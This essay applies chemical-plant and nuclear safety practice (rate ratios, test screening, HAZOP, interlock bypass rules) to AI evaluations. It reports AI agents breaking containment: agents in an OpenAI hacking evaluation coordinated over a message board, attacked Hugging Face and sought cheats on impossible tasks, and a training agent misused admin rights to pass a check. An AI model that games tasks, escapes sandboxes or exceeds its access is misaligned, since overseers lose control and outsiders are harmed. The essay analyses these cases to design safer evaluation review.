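*An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) covers 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each of which cost more than 50 million dollars. Jarvis and Goddard, both insurance engineers, recorded what each plant was doing at the time. To show how much the definition matters, the table adds up their categories and applies the formula, with 5 and 10 per cent as assumed shares of time.

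| What counts as non-routine | Losses out of 100 | Ratio at 5% of the time | Ratio at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup only | 19 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| All planned, infrequent operations | 30 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Planned operations and maintenance | 47 | 17 | 8 |
| All of these, plus upsets and emergencies | 64 | 34 | 16 |

A wider definition also covers more hours, so the true ratio would rise less steeply than the table suggests. The last row is the least useful for judging planned runs. An upset precedes many accidents, so counting it as a separate kind of operation comes close to counting the accident twice. The second row is closest to a planned non-routine run and gives a ratio of roughly four to eight. Even that category is broad, because Jarvis and Goddard include batch operations and switching between pieces of equipment, which some sites do every day.

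*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports that more than 90 per cent of the operations-related losses in the same set of 100 happened during transient operations or maintenance. That figure excludes 43 losses in which pipes, vessels or seals failed, mostly from corrosion. According to Jarvis and Goddard, 72 per cent of those failures happened during normal operation.

Another problem is that insurers select accidents for their collections by cost, and the CSB selects them by severity. Studies that include less serious incidents find a different pattern, with most incidents happening during normal operation. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents, more than half of which were events such as tank overfills that killed nobody. About 75 per cent of the 79 happened during normal operation.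 The paper cites two other studies, in which the shares were 69 per cent of 81 incidents and 60 per cent of 326 incidents in the Netherlands.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because the paper notes that its figures are not adjusted for time. If the remaining quarter of the incidents fell in 5 per cent of the hours, non-routine operation still had about six times as many incidents per hour as routine operation.

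Severity may explain much of the difference between the collections. In the Dutch data, maintenance accounted for a fifth of the incidents but four of the five deaths. Similarly, CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that only three of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during startup of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. People gather around equipment when they start or repair it, which would raise the number of casualties even if accidents were no more frequent.

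Risk per hour may also be the wrong measure, because operators open valves, light burners and connect hoses far more often during startup than in steady running. If they carry out 20 times as many actions an hour and each action is equally risky, the risk per hour will be about 20 times as high, even though no single action is more dangerous. In that case, reducing the number of manual steps would help more than taking extra care at each one.

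The direction of the effect holds despite these uncertainties. With the broad definitions, the ratio stays above one unless non-routine work takes up a quarter or more of a plant's time, which nobody claims. The size of the effect is much less certain. Ratios of 19 or 57 are calculated correctly but depend on a guessed time share, so they should not be used to set a safety target.

### Five reasons for the higher rate

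CCPS attributes startup hazards to imprecise instructions, inexperience, unusual plant conditions, time pressure and long hours. Bridges and Marshall also cite missing protection as a cause. The accident reports support some of these explanations better than others.

**Unknown state of the plant.** Idle equipment may not be in the condition its operators assume. At First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, a distillation column exploded in October 2002, five weeks after staff had shut it down. They thought it was isolated, but steam was leaking through closed valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a chemical left inside. The chemical decomposed, and the explosion injured three workers. The US Chemical Safety Board now advises plants to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in idle equipment.

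Startup can also expose existing damage. Eight of the mechanical failures that Jarvis and Goddard studied happened during startup, when changing conditions revealed weaknesses that nobody had noticed in steady running.

**Inexact procedures.** A written procedure tends to describe the usual case, and people get few chances to correct it when the operation is infrequent. In June 2013 the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, was switching to a spare heat exchanger that had stood idle for 16 months. Propane had got into the spare, and closed valves cut the exchanger off from the pressure relief system. The propane expanded when hot water entered, and about three minutes later the exchanger burst, killing two people. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes the operating procedures as generic and says they did not specify the valves or the order of steps.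 Clarke writes that there was no procedure for the switch.

People improvise when the procedure doesn't cover their situation. In November 2014, workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, spent several days trying to clear a blocked pipe during a restart. They warmed it with hot water and opened valves into a vent system without the formal review required for such a change. When the blockage dissolved, the toxic liquid behind it flowed through the vent system into a building where other people were working, and four employees died.

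**Lack of practice.** Operators of a reliable plant get little experience of starting it. Clarke notes that with better control systems and longer intervals between shutdowns, operators may go years without a transient or an emergency. Ostrowski and Keim make the same point and add that operators then rely more on the written procedure, which may be poor for the reasons above.

Bridges and Marshall describe an explosion at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, where an operator and two very inexperienced helpers were lighting a heater after a two-week shutdown. They lit the pilot flame without checking the firebox for gas. Fuel had collected there, and the explosion killed one employee. Training can also lag behind changes in equipment. In 2008, operators at Bayer CropScience restarted a unit with a control system they had not properly learned.

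**Time pressure and fatigue.** A plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so managers want it back in service. Staff may already have worked long hours during the shutdown. *Understanding and managing risk during transient operations*, a paper published through AIChE, links significant incidents to quick decisions made without adequate understanding of the hazards. CSB recommends limits on working hours because people judge their own tiredness badly.

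This explanation has the least evidence in these publications, since neither CCPS nor CSB illustrates its warning with a case of fatigue. The delayed turbine test at Chernobyl may have been run under time pressure, because the unit was about to close for maintenance, but that is an inference from the schedule.

**Protection is often reduced when it is most likely to be needed.** The four conditions above make a dangerous error or upset more frequent, and according to Bridges and Marshall, many safeguards are bypassed or not fully effective in the same modes. As with the fuel tank, the two effects multiply. An increase of slightly more than fourfold in each is enough to produce a ratio of 19, so large ratios are less surprising than they first appear.

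At Catlettsburg, the operators had bypassed safety shutdown features on the heater. These features mattered most when the heater was being lit, because that was when unburnt gas was most likely to ignite.

Clarke's account of Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, shows how an emergency provision can have the same effect. In April 2004 an operator was cleaning one of the 24 reactors in a building. He apparently went down to drain it but stopped at the reactor in the same position in another group, which was full and under pressure. An interlock kept that reactor's bottom valve shut. An earlier owner had installed air hoses to override the interlock in an emergency, and the valve could not have opened without such a bypass. Flammable gas filled the building and exploded, killing five operators. The rules required a supervisor to authorise the override but not to witness its use.

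### What the figures can and cannot tell AI developers

Outsiders cannot calculate a rate ratio for AI test runs. They would need the share of serious incidents that happened with safeguards reduced and the share of all agent activity that took place in such runs. Developers seldom publish the number of runs, although Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a total of 122 in one case. The figures of 19, 57 and the more cautious four to eight describe chemical plants, so they cannot be used as the ratio for AI test runs.

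The count of incidents is also unreliable. Most become public because a developer or a victim chooses to disclose them, and some may never be noticed. An agent's attack is easier to miss than a refinery fire; OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it had ended. The known cases probably over-represent attacks that reached outsiders, because a break-in at another company involves a second party who may report it, while the takeover of an internal server does not.

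Even a published number of runs would need careful reading. If 100 independent runs end without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But OpenAI's agents were not independent, and a developer could truthfully report the failure rate per agent or per evaluation. At most a few per cent of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, but the same events count as one failed evaluation, out of a total that OpenAI has not published.

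Figures for AI would also go out of date faster than those for refineries. Petrol burns the same way it did in 1992, so an old collection of refinery accidents still describes the same hazard. But a new AI model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained all its predecessors, and the absence of escapes by those models would give little warning of this.

The reasons for failure apply to AI more readily than the failure rates do, because they depend on conditions that people can check in a particular run. One of these reasons, an unknown state, applied when OpenAI decided to resume its evaluation in July, though it is unclear whether time pressure also played a part.

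Of these causes, the removal of protection applies most strongly to AI hacking evaluations. Starting up a chemical plant puts extra demand on its safeguards as an unwanted side effect. In a hacking evaluation, testers create that demand on purpose by telling a capable agent to break into software while the classifiers that might block it are switched off.

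## Deciding which runs need approval and analysing their hazards

A safety review can prevent an accident only if someone submits the run for review. Organisations that review special tests therefore first make a quicker decision, called screening, about which tests need a full review and which staff may carry out without one.

Missing a dangerous run in screening is serious because the run then skips all the later checks. The share of dangerous runs an organisation catches is the share that screening picks out multiplied by the share of those in which the full review finds the danger. If screening picks out half of the dangerous runs and reviewers find the danger in 90 per cent of those, the organisation catches 45 per cent. Raising the reviewers' rate to 99 per cent would increase the total only to just under 50 per cent, whereas raising the screening rate to 90 per cent would increase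 it to 81 per cent.

### The American rule for nuclear reactors

The best-developed rule for screening tests is *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), in the US Code of Federal Regulations. It lets the company that runs a US reactor carry out some new tests on its own authority. For others, the company must first get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its licence.

A new test comes under the rule if it uses or controls any part of the plant in a way that is outside the design limits in the final safety analysis report, or inconsistent with the report's analyses. The company writes this report to obtain its licence and keeps it up to date. The report describes the plant and contains the analyses that show the safety equipment will work.

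This definition doesn't depend on the test's purpose. The planners at Chernobyl considered their turbine test electrical, but they also told operators to disconnect the emergency cooling. The American rule covers a test without emergency cooling if the plant's safety analysis assumes that cooling is available.

The company then checks whether the test would require a change to the technical specifications, the operating limits and conditions attached to the licence. It needs the NRC's approval if the test would require such a change or if it meets any of eight criteria, which fall into five groups.

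| What the company considers | When it needs approval first |
|---|---|
| Accidents already analysed | The test would make one more frequent, or its consequences worse, by more than a minimal amount |
| Failures of safety equipment already analysed | The test would make one more likely, or its consequences worse, by more than a minimal amount |
| New kinds of event | The test could cause an accident of a different type, or an equipment failure with a different result |
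| Barriers that hold in radioactive material | The test would exceed or alter a design limit for one of them |
| Methods of analysis | The test would depart from a method used in the safety analysis |

The criteria let a company slightly increase a risk it has already analysed, but their wording makes no such allowance for a new type of accident. This is sensible for experiments, because nobody can judge whether an increase is minimal if the analysis doesn't include the event.

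The company applies the criteria itself. It must write down why it decided that a test did not need approval, keep its records of tests for five years and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. If the company wrongly decides that a test does not need approval, the NRC may therefore not find out until long after the test has taken place.

The NRC examined this weakness in *Task CH1*, part of its follow-up to the Chernobyl accident. It reported that companies carried out thousands of these reviews successfully each year, but that some were inadequate, so the agency did not always have the chance to examine tests it should have seen beforehand. The NRC later rewrote the whole rule, and its *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains to inspectors which tests need a written evaluation and which need prior approval.

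The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the rule in two ways. Companies could use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is no more than minimal, and they could change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026).

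Calculated figures could make "minimal" less a matter of opinion, but a risk calculation is only useful for a test if it covers the state the plant will be in during that test. In its Chernobyl follow-up, the NRC noted that nearly all such studies then concentrated on reactors at full power, although the accident had happened at low power. Analysts have since studied other states, but the tests least likely to be covered are those that put a plant in a new state.

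### Change reviews and start-up reviews in chemical plants

In the United States, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard requires chemical plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to run their own approval system, called management of change. Chemical plants there do not usually ask a regulator to approve individual tests.

The system covers all changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures except replacements in kind, such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. Before making a change, the company must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also inform and train affected workers before they start up the changed process. The time limit is especially important for tests, because a temporary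 hose can stay in place for years if nobody has set a date for removing it.

OSHA's standard has no separate category for tests. A trial counts as a change if it needs a new procedure or a temporary connection, but not if it stays within the existing instructions. Changes made in the middle of a job are the hardest to catch. The workers at La Porte were changing the process when they opened valves into the vent system, although they were only trying to clear a blocked pipe.

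A pre-startup safety review takes place after a plant is built or modified and before the dangerous chemicals go in. OSHA requires it for new plants, and for modified plants if the change is large enough to alter the plant's safety documents. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, the operating and emergency procedures are ready, and the operators are trained. For a new plant, they also check that someone has analysed the hazards and dealt with the resulting recommendations. For a modified plant, they check that the management-of-change work is complete.

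Management of change reviews the plan for a change, and the start-up review then checks what people have built. The level switch at Buncefield shows why a plant needs both. Even if the plan to install it was sound, only someone who inspected the finished switch would have seen that its padlock was missing.

The start-up requirement does not cover restarting an unmodified unit that has stood idle for a year, even though this is a non-routine run. Leaks, corrosion or trapped liquid may have changed the unit's condition as much as a modification would, so a careful company reviews such restarts anyway.

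### Apollo 1, a test that nobody classed as hazardous

Screening often fails because people look for familiar dangers and find none. The best-known case is the fire that killed three American astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, on 27 January 1967.

The crew were inside their spacecraft on the launch pad for a rehearsal, about a month before the planned flight. American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery* explains that in this "plugs out" test, technicians would disconnect the ground cables to show that the spacecraft and its rocket could work on their own power. A thousand people were on duty to support it. Fire broke out in the sealed cabin before the test was finished, and the crew could not get out.

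The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up to investigate the fire, thought a minor fault in equipment or wiring had probably started it, but never identified the fault. More importantly here, the Board concluded that the organisations responsible for planning the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous", as quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), an extract from a Senate report, the conditions were "extremely hazardous", and neither the agency nor its contractor had recognised this.

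The finding does not include a reason for the mistake. The usual explanation is that the rocket carried no fuel. People at a launch site had good reason to associate danger with propellants and explosives, so a rocket with empty tanks would have seemed safe to work on.

The main danger was the cabin atmosphere, which was pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. It held more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air, and materials that are hard to light in air burn fiercely in those conditions. In space the crew would have breathed oxygen at less than a third of that pressure, so in this respect the ground test was more dangerous than the flight. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the cabin pressure held it shut.

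The news site BTW Media lists six conditions that the Board blamed for the disaster, none of which depended on fuel in the rocket. They were the pressurised oxygen, the amount of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable pipes carrying a flammable coolant, poor means of escape, and poor provision for rescue and medical help.

NASA already had a system for approving dangerous tests, shown in a chart in the records of the Apollo 204 Review Board. The contractor's safety staff looked for hazards in each test procedure. Hazardous operations then went through formal approval, as did any later revisions that affected them. Formal approval therefore depended on someone first judging the operation hazardous. NASA had not judged the plugs-out test hazardous, so the space centre did not use its normal precautions for a dangerous test. Apollo Explorer reports that the centre's own safety office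 thought this finding was the key to the whole report.

Some of those precautions would have been particularly useful on the launch pad. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* points out that a quick exit can protect a crew from fire only during tests on the ground, because a crew in space has nowhere to go. Nobody can say whether a rescue team and a better hatch would have saved the three men, but the planners considered the test harmless, so they had no reason to provide either.

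A list of dangerous substances would have missed this hazard even if everyone had followed it carefully. Asking about the conditions of the test would have been better: what could burn or burst, how quickly, who would be close by, and how they would get out. The American nuclear rule also guards against this mistake by requiring a company to give written reasons when it decides that a test needs no approval. Having to explain in writing why a sealed cabin full of oxygen is not hazardous gives someone at least one chance to notice the problem.

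### The "routine testing" at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its July evaluation as "routine testing". That fits the procedure, since the company regularly measures what its models can do, but several things about this run were not routine. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company also removed the classifiers and let some agents do far more reasoning than its public products allow.

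Neither the nuclear rule nor OSHA's standard applies to AI companies, but both suggest that a screening question would have identified running a new model through a familiar test as a change, even if every setting stayed the same. A new model is not a replacement in kind for an old one, because its abilities are unknown and the evaluation is meant to measure them.

The message board that an internal team noticed in May could also have met the nuclear criterion on new types of accident. If OpenAI's safety analysis had covered only agents working alone, agents helping each other to escape would have been a new type of accident, and the next hacking evaluation would have needed approval from outside the team. After the server was rebuilt in July, the evaluations would also have needed something like a start-up review before resuming.

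This argument benefits from hindsight. AI companies also test new models constantly, and if every new model triggers a full review, reviewers will soon approve forms without reading them. A practical screen would have to be short and select a minority of runs. It could look for a combination of features, such as a more capable model, reduced safeguards and any route to a shared system. A run with all of these features might need a full review, while a run with only one might just need a written explanation.

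In its plan to prevent another incident, OpenAI sets stricter rules for "high-risk or untrusted" work, which may no longer reach the internet directly or through another system. It doesn't explain how staff will decide which work belongs in that category. The Apollo fire suggests that this decision deserves as much attention as the rules.

The nuclear rule also depends on a written analysis, and AI companies may not have an equivalent. A reactor operator can check whether a test falls outside the analysis, and the regulator has a copy. To check a sandbox run in the same way, a reviewer would need a document stating which models the sandbox can hold and which attacks it should withstand.

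### Analysing the steps of the run

Reviewers need to analyse the hazards of the run itself. Many hazard studies cover only normal operation, even when the plant is most dangerous at other times. Kentucky's safety inspectors cited the Catlettsburg refinery after the heater explosion because its hazard study had considered only the unit's normal operation. The company agreed to rewrite its procedures and study what would happen if people departed from them.

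The usual method is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides the plant into sections and considers what would happen in each if the flow, temperature, pressure or level were too high or too low. Bridges and Marshall estimate that this approach finds only 5 to 10 per cent of the possible accidents during startup, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. Bridges sells the alternative, but the reasoning is sound, because a team that assumes steady operation will count on safeguards that do not work at other times.

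Their main example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005 as operators were starting up a distillation column. An earlier study had concluded that the column's highest level switch was not critical, because equipment before and after the column would show that something was wrong and an operator checked the level twice a shift. During startup, however, operators routinely filled the column above the switch, and unusual readings on the neighbouring equipment were expected. Bridges and Marshall think a study of the startup would probably have identified the switch as critical, and might have led the company to move it higher and connect it to an automatic shutoff. They are judging with hindsight, but any operator present could have told the study team about the overfilling.

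An older form of HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, works through the written procedure instead. The team takes one action at a time and uses a set of guide words to consider how it might go wrong. Somebody might skip the action, do only part of it, do too much or too little, do it out of sequence, do something else as well, or use the wrong device. With an optional guide word, "missing", the team also looks for steps that the procedure should contain but doesn't. For less dangerous work, it is enough to ask what happens if a step is not done and what happens if it is done wrongly.

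Even a perfect procedure needs the analysis, because the aim is to find out whether the plant can survive a mistake. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of a mistake in following a procedure at more than one in 100, and as high as one in ten per task when people are tired, hurried or out of practice. They want the team to include at least two operators, one senior and one junior, and to look for the causes behind "operator error", such as badly labelled valves or one person having to do two jobs at once.

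In one example, a team studied a refinery's procedure for responding to a loss of cooling water. The second step was to shut the valves that fed two reactors, and the third was to stop the pump that supplied them. Following this order would leave the pump pushing against closed valves, which could damage its seals and start a fire. The team learned that operators usually stopped the pump first. They had not told anyone about this correction, so a newcomer who trusted the written procedure would have made the mistake.

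### Five steps on a fuel tank

A proof test of a high-level trip, like the one on the petrol tank described earlier, is short enough to analyse in full. In this example, the tank shares a supply pipeline with others, and its trip shuts the whole pipeline. The sensor has a test lever like the one at Buncefield. Raising the lever simulates a high level, but without its padlock the lever can drop and disable the sensor. The written procedure has five steps.

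| Step | Skipped | Late | Out of order | Done wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close this tank's inlet valve by hand | The tank can fill with its trip off | No harm if step 2 waits | After step 2: the tank can fill without a trip in the meantime | Closing another tank's valve leaves this one open to the pipeline |
| 2. Bypass the trip | The test shuts the pipeline | No harm if step 3 waits | After step 3: the test has already shut the pipeline | Another tank loses its trip, perhaps while it is filling |
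| 3. Raise the lever and check for the signal | A faulty sensor returns to service | The bypass lasts longer than planned | After step 5: the test shuts the pipeline | Reading another tank's signal lets a faulty sensor pass |
| 4. Return the lever and padlock it | The lever still signals a high level, so the pipeline shuts at step 5 | The bypass lasts longer than planned | After step 5: the pipeline has already shut | An unlocked lever can drop and disable the sensor |
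| 5. Remove the bypass | The trip stays off for the next filling | The trip is off if filling starts first | Before step 4: the raised lever shuts the pipeline | A partly removed bypass leaves the trip off |

Mistakes that shut the pipeline are a nuisance, but everybody notices them at once. If the technician bypasses the wrong tank, leaves the lever unlocked or removes only half the bypass, the mistake is more dangerous because the site looks normal until a tank overfills.

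Applying the guide word "missing" reveals two more problems. No step specifies when the operator should reopen the inlet valve, so filling could resume while the technician is still working. And no one confirms that the trip works after step 5. The obvious way to check is to raise the lever again with the bypass off, when no tank is filling, and watch the pipeline valve close.

That second test would reveal a forgotten bypass, but it requires an unlocked lever, so it cannot show that the technician has locked the lever afterwards. A second person should therefore inspect the padlock before the operator opens the inlet valve.

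At the error rates Bridges and Marshall give, a site that tests 20 such tanks once a year each would make between one mistake every five years and two mistakes a year. Only some of these would be dangerous, but the site would eventually make a dangerous one. The analysis shows which mistakes the site would fail to notice.

The method is limited by what the reviewers know, so choosing them well is as important as the guide words. A team using it on the Chernobyl turbine test would have come to the step "hold the reactor at 700 megawatts" and asked what would happen at 200, but only someone who understood the reactor's behaviour at low power could have answered.

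### The design of an AI test as a hazard

People carry out only a small part of an AI evaluation. They choose the model and its settings, issue credentials, and start and end the run. A team can analyse these steps in the same way as the tank test. During the run, the agent chooses its own steps, possibly thousands of them. Nobody can list these in advance, but reviewers can examine the task, tools and time limit the agent will receive.

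The tasks in ExploitGym turned out to be part of the hazard. Its developers had warned that some of the 898 tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of them (22 per cent) despite many attempts. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent came from this group.

The rate-ratio formula used earlier for chemical plants gives (0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47. If OpenAI counted each discussed task once, an unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved.

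OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board at higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much they can think.

These two findings may partly describe the same thing, because an agent stops when it solves a task but continues with an impossible one until its allowance runs out. Suppose each attempt carries a one in 1,000 chance that the agent will cross a boundary. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for a solvable task that takes 20 attempts and 63 per cent for an impossible task attempted 1,000 times. Agents would then cross a boundary on about 14 of the 700 solvable tasks and 125 of the 198 impossible ones. The impossible tasks would account for 90 per cent of the total, close to OpenAI's 93 per cent, even though each attempt carries the same risk on both kinds of task.

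The attempt numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the 93 per cent figure alone can't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of long runs. The outside investigators found that many agents had concluded that their tasks had no proper solution and were looking for a cheat, which suggests that impossibility matters apart from run length. Reviewers should therefore consider both whether a task might be impossible and how long the run will be.

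### What to ask about impossible tasks

The first step is to check whether anybody has solved each task by the intended route in the environment that the agents will use. A solution on the dataset builder's own computer isn't enough. OpenAI accidentally made the spreadsheet task of 8 May impossible by combining a task that needed online documents with a sandbox that had no internet access. Anyone who tightens a sandbox should expect to make some tasks impossible and should recheck the tasks afterwards.

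OpenAI admits that it can't guarantee that every training task has a proper solution, because of faults in its systems and the scale of the work. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a specific update time on a test website, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time. The training process rewarded it for this, which may have taught the model to look for similar workarounds in the future.

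Removing every unsolved task would make the evaluation less useful. If a new model solves one that no earlier model could solve, that may be the most important result of the run. A reasonable compromise is to have an expert solve the doubtful tasks or confirm that they are broken. Any that remain uncertain can go into a separate run with fewer agents and stronger isolation.

Reviewers should also ask what an agent can do when it gets stuck. If only a captured flag counts, the agent gets no credit for honestly reporting that the task seems broken. Giving credit for well-supported reports might reduce the incentive to cheat. But it might also encourage agents to give up on tasks that are merely difficult, which would make the model look less capable than it is. Evaluators would therefore need to check a sample of the reports.

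### What to ask about long runs

There are good reasons to let agents work for a long time. A determined attacker could pay for long runs too, and a test that stops early would underestimate the threat. But the team should be able to say what it expects the longest runs to add. It can start with a low limit on run length, count how many more tasks the agents solve each time it raises the limit, and stop raising it when they solve no new ones, because longer runs would then add exposure and hardly any information.

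The calculation should also include the number of agents. A one-hour run with ten agents is ten agent-hours, while the same settings with 10,000 agents give 10,000 agent-hours. If the agents can reach a shared server, the difference is greater than these figures suggest, because one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others. An approval should therefore specify the model, the allowance, the number of agents and the systems they can reach, and the run should go back for screening if any of these changes.

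## Choosing which protections to switch off and what replaces them

The approval for a non-routine run should also list the protections that will be off. Without a list, the people at the controls will decide for themselves whether to switch off an interlock that gets in their way, often late in a difficult job. For each protection, the planners should state why it has to be off, disable as little of it as possible, and set a time limit. They should put a compensating measure in its place and keep a record that everyone involved can see.

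### Five rules for a bypass

Testers who want to switch off an interlock should specify which step of the test it would prevent. A vague reason, such as avoiding unwanted shutdowns, would justify leaving the interlock off for the whole run.

If a process needs the same bypass every time, the design is probably at fault. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis, a consultancy that sells software for managing safety systems, applies this to forcing. An engineer forces a value by using the programming computer to hold it fixed, regardless of the sensor readings. As Marszal reads the IEC standard for automatic safety systems, engineers may do this for maintenance, under a written procedure and with restricted access, but not to move a process from one step to the next. If the process can't advance without forcing, engineers should correct the program.

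Disabling as little as possible often means bypassing a single sensor. Suppose a tank has three level sensors, and the trip closes the inlet valve when any two read high. A technician repairing one sensor can hold its signal at a normal reading, and the trip will still close the valve if the other two both read high. If the technician forces the result of the vote instead, the valve stays open whatever the sensors read.

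The second edition of the IEC standard requires plants to set a maximum time for any bypass during repair or testing, as the safety engineer Derbyshire explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (2016). The limit should come from the calculation engineers used to show that the safety system was reliable enough. That calculation assumes that a failed device stays out of service for a certain time, often 72 hours. Marszal traces the figure to a device that fails at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon and isn't repaired until Monday's day shift. Other plants assume eight hours, which Derbyshire thinks is often too optimistic. The standard now calls for plants to keep spare parts ready, so that they don't have to extend a bypass while a part is on order. If the work is unfinished when the time runs out, the calculation no longer covers the bypass, so an extension should require a new approval.

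Marszal recommends treating each bypass as a temporary change under the plant's management-of-change system, with approvals from instrument engineers, operations and management. The system then lists the bypass as active until someone closes it, and sends reminders when it is overdue. His company sells such a system, but a board in the control room could serve the same purpose at a small site. The standard, as Schneider Electric quotes it, also requires the plant to tell operators what to do before and during the bypass and before ending it, and how long it may last.

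The best compensating measure is a second device that does the same job and remains active. If there isn't one, a person usually has to take over. Marszal wants written instructions that name the reading to watch, the value at which to act and the action to take. He also wants a check that a person could realistically act in time. The standard ties the measure to limits on the process itself, which can give the person more time. On the petrol tank described earlier, a worker standing in for the trip had seven minutes between the alarm and the overflow. Filling at half the rate would give the worker 14 minutes.

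### The restart at Bayer CropScience

In August 2008 a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and two workers died. Operators restarting a unit after a long shutdown had bypassed an interlock, which some of them were used to doing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) explained why bypassing it had worked before and why it failed this time.

The unit made methomyl, a pesticide ingredient. A vessel called the residue treater used heat to break down the methomyl left in the waste solvent, a reaction that itself gives off heat. In normal operation, the vessel held solvent at about 135°C and the waste flowed in slowly, so the methomyl broke down as it arrived. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate and could react all at once when the temperature rose. The original designers had concluded that no pressure relief system could protect the vessel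 if the methomyl became too concentrated.

Three interlocks therefore controlled the valve that fed waste into the vessel. They kept it shut if the contents were too cold, if the pressure was too high, or if the solvent was not circulating.

The heater was too small to bring the solvent to the required temperature, and CSB says Bayer's managers had long known this. When the solvent was about five degrees short, some operators bypassed the interlocks, opened the valve by hand and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

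Before the August restart, Bayer had replaced the residue treater vessel and the control system. The staff skipped a trial run with solvent alone, so nobody filled or heated the vessel. An operator bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about four in the morning on 28 August, the operator opened the valve and waste began to run into the nearly empty, unheated vessel.

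Faults earlier in the process had also left the waste with up to 40 per cent methomyl, nearly twice the normal amount. Laboratory samples had revealed part of the problem, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not review the results. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was on.

That evening an operator started the circulation pump while the vessel's contents were at 60 to 65°C. Twenty-four minutes later the temperature began to rise. When the pressure alarm sounded at about 10.25 pm, the operator in the control room suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check it. The vessel exploded eight minutes later, killing one and fatally burning the other.

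| Rule | What happened at Bayer |
|---|---|
| State the need | Operators bypassed the temperature interlock out of habit, to make up for a weak heater |
| Disable as little as possible | At least two of the three interlocks on the feed valve were off |
| Set a time limit | The programmers' bypass was still in place when the feed began |
| Keep a visible record | The day shift's outside operator did not know that the feed had started |
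| Put a compensating measure in place | Samples from the vessel could have revealed the danger, but nobody took them |

Operators had been in the habit of bypassing the interlock when the vessel was five degrees short of the temperature limit. But a bypass removes the limit altogether, so it also let them start with a cold vessel. If Bayer had reviewed the limit and lowered it by five degrees, operators could have started without a bypass, and the interlock should still have kept the valve shut on 28 August. With a larger heater, no change would have been needed.

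CSB's report gives conflicting accounts of how the operators bypassed the temperature interlock. It first describes a password that the operators did not have, but later criticizes the new control system for lacking password control. The American version of the IEC standard calls for keys or passwords on bypass switches. In both accounts, the people running the unit could switch off an interlock without anyone reviewing the decision.

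Bayer's hazard analysis could not have caught this, because the team assumed the interlocks worked during every phase of operation. The analysis covered 37 sections of the unit in about 72 hours of meetings, or about two hours each. CSB recommended that Bayer revise its analyses to cover safeguards bypassed during startup. CSB later accepted the company's response, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2017).

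Another protection was missing, though nobody had chosen to remove it. The unit's air monitors for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical stored near the residue treater, had been faulty since May. Staff in Bayer's emergency centre assumed that the monitors would sound an alarm if the chemical escaped. Debris from the explosion hit the steel blanket around the chemical's tank but did not penetrate it. A record of bypasses should include broken devices as well as disabled ones, because both leave the same gap in protection.

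In its digest on startups, CSB concludes that nobody should bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown. This is stricter than the IEC standard, which allows a bypass with adequate compensating measures. It also seems to conflict with the example of the pump that can't start until someone overrides its low-flow interlock. However, a designer can plan that override in advance and make it end after a few seconds. CSB's rule is a good one for the situation it is aimed at, in which a tired operator improvises a bypass because the equipment isn't working properly.

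### Relaxing protection only while the hazard is low

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires the danger to be reduced when a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled (section 1.2.5 of the essential safety requirements). For example, a technician may have to stand beside a moving robot to adjust it.

The switch that selects this mode must do four things at once. It must disable all other modes. It must allow dangerous movements only while the operator keeps pressing a control. It must allow them only under conditions of reduced risk, which often means low speed. And it must prevent them from being started by touching the machine's sensors, whether deliberately or by accident. If a manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, the switch must activate other measures that make the work area safe. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive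 in January 2027, keeps these conditions under the same section number.

The robot's manufacturer decides in advance which protections to switch off and what replaces them. The same switch disables the guard and slows the robot, so a technician who uses it as intended can't forget to slow the robot down. At Bayer, the bypass let the feed start but did nothing to make the vessel safer.

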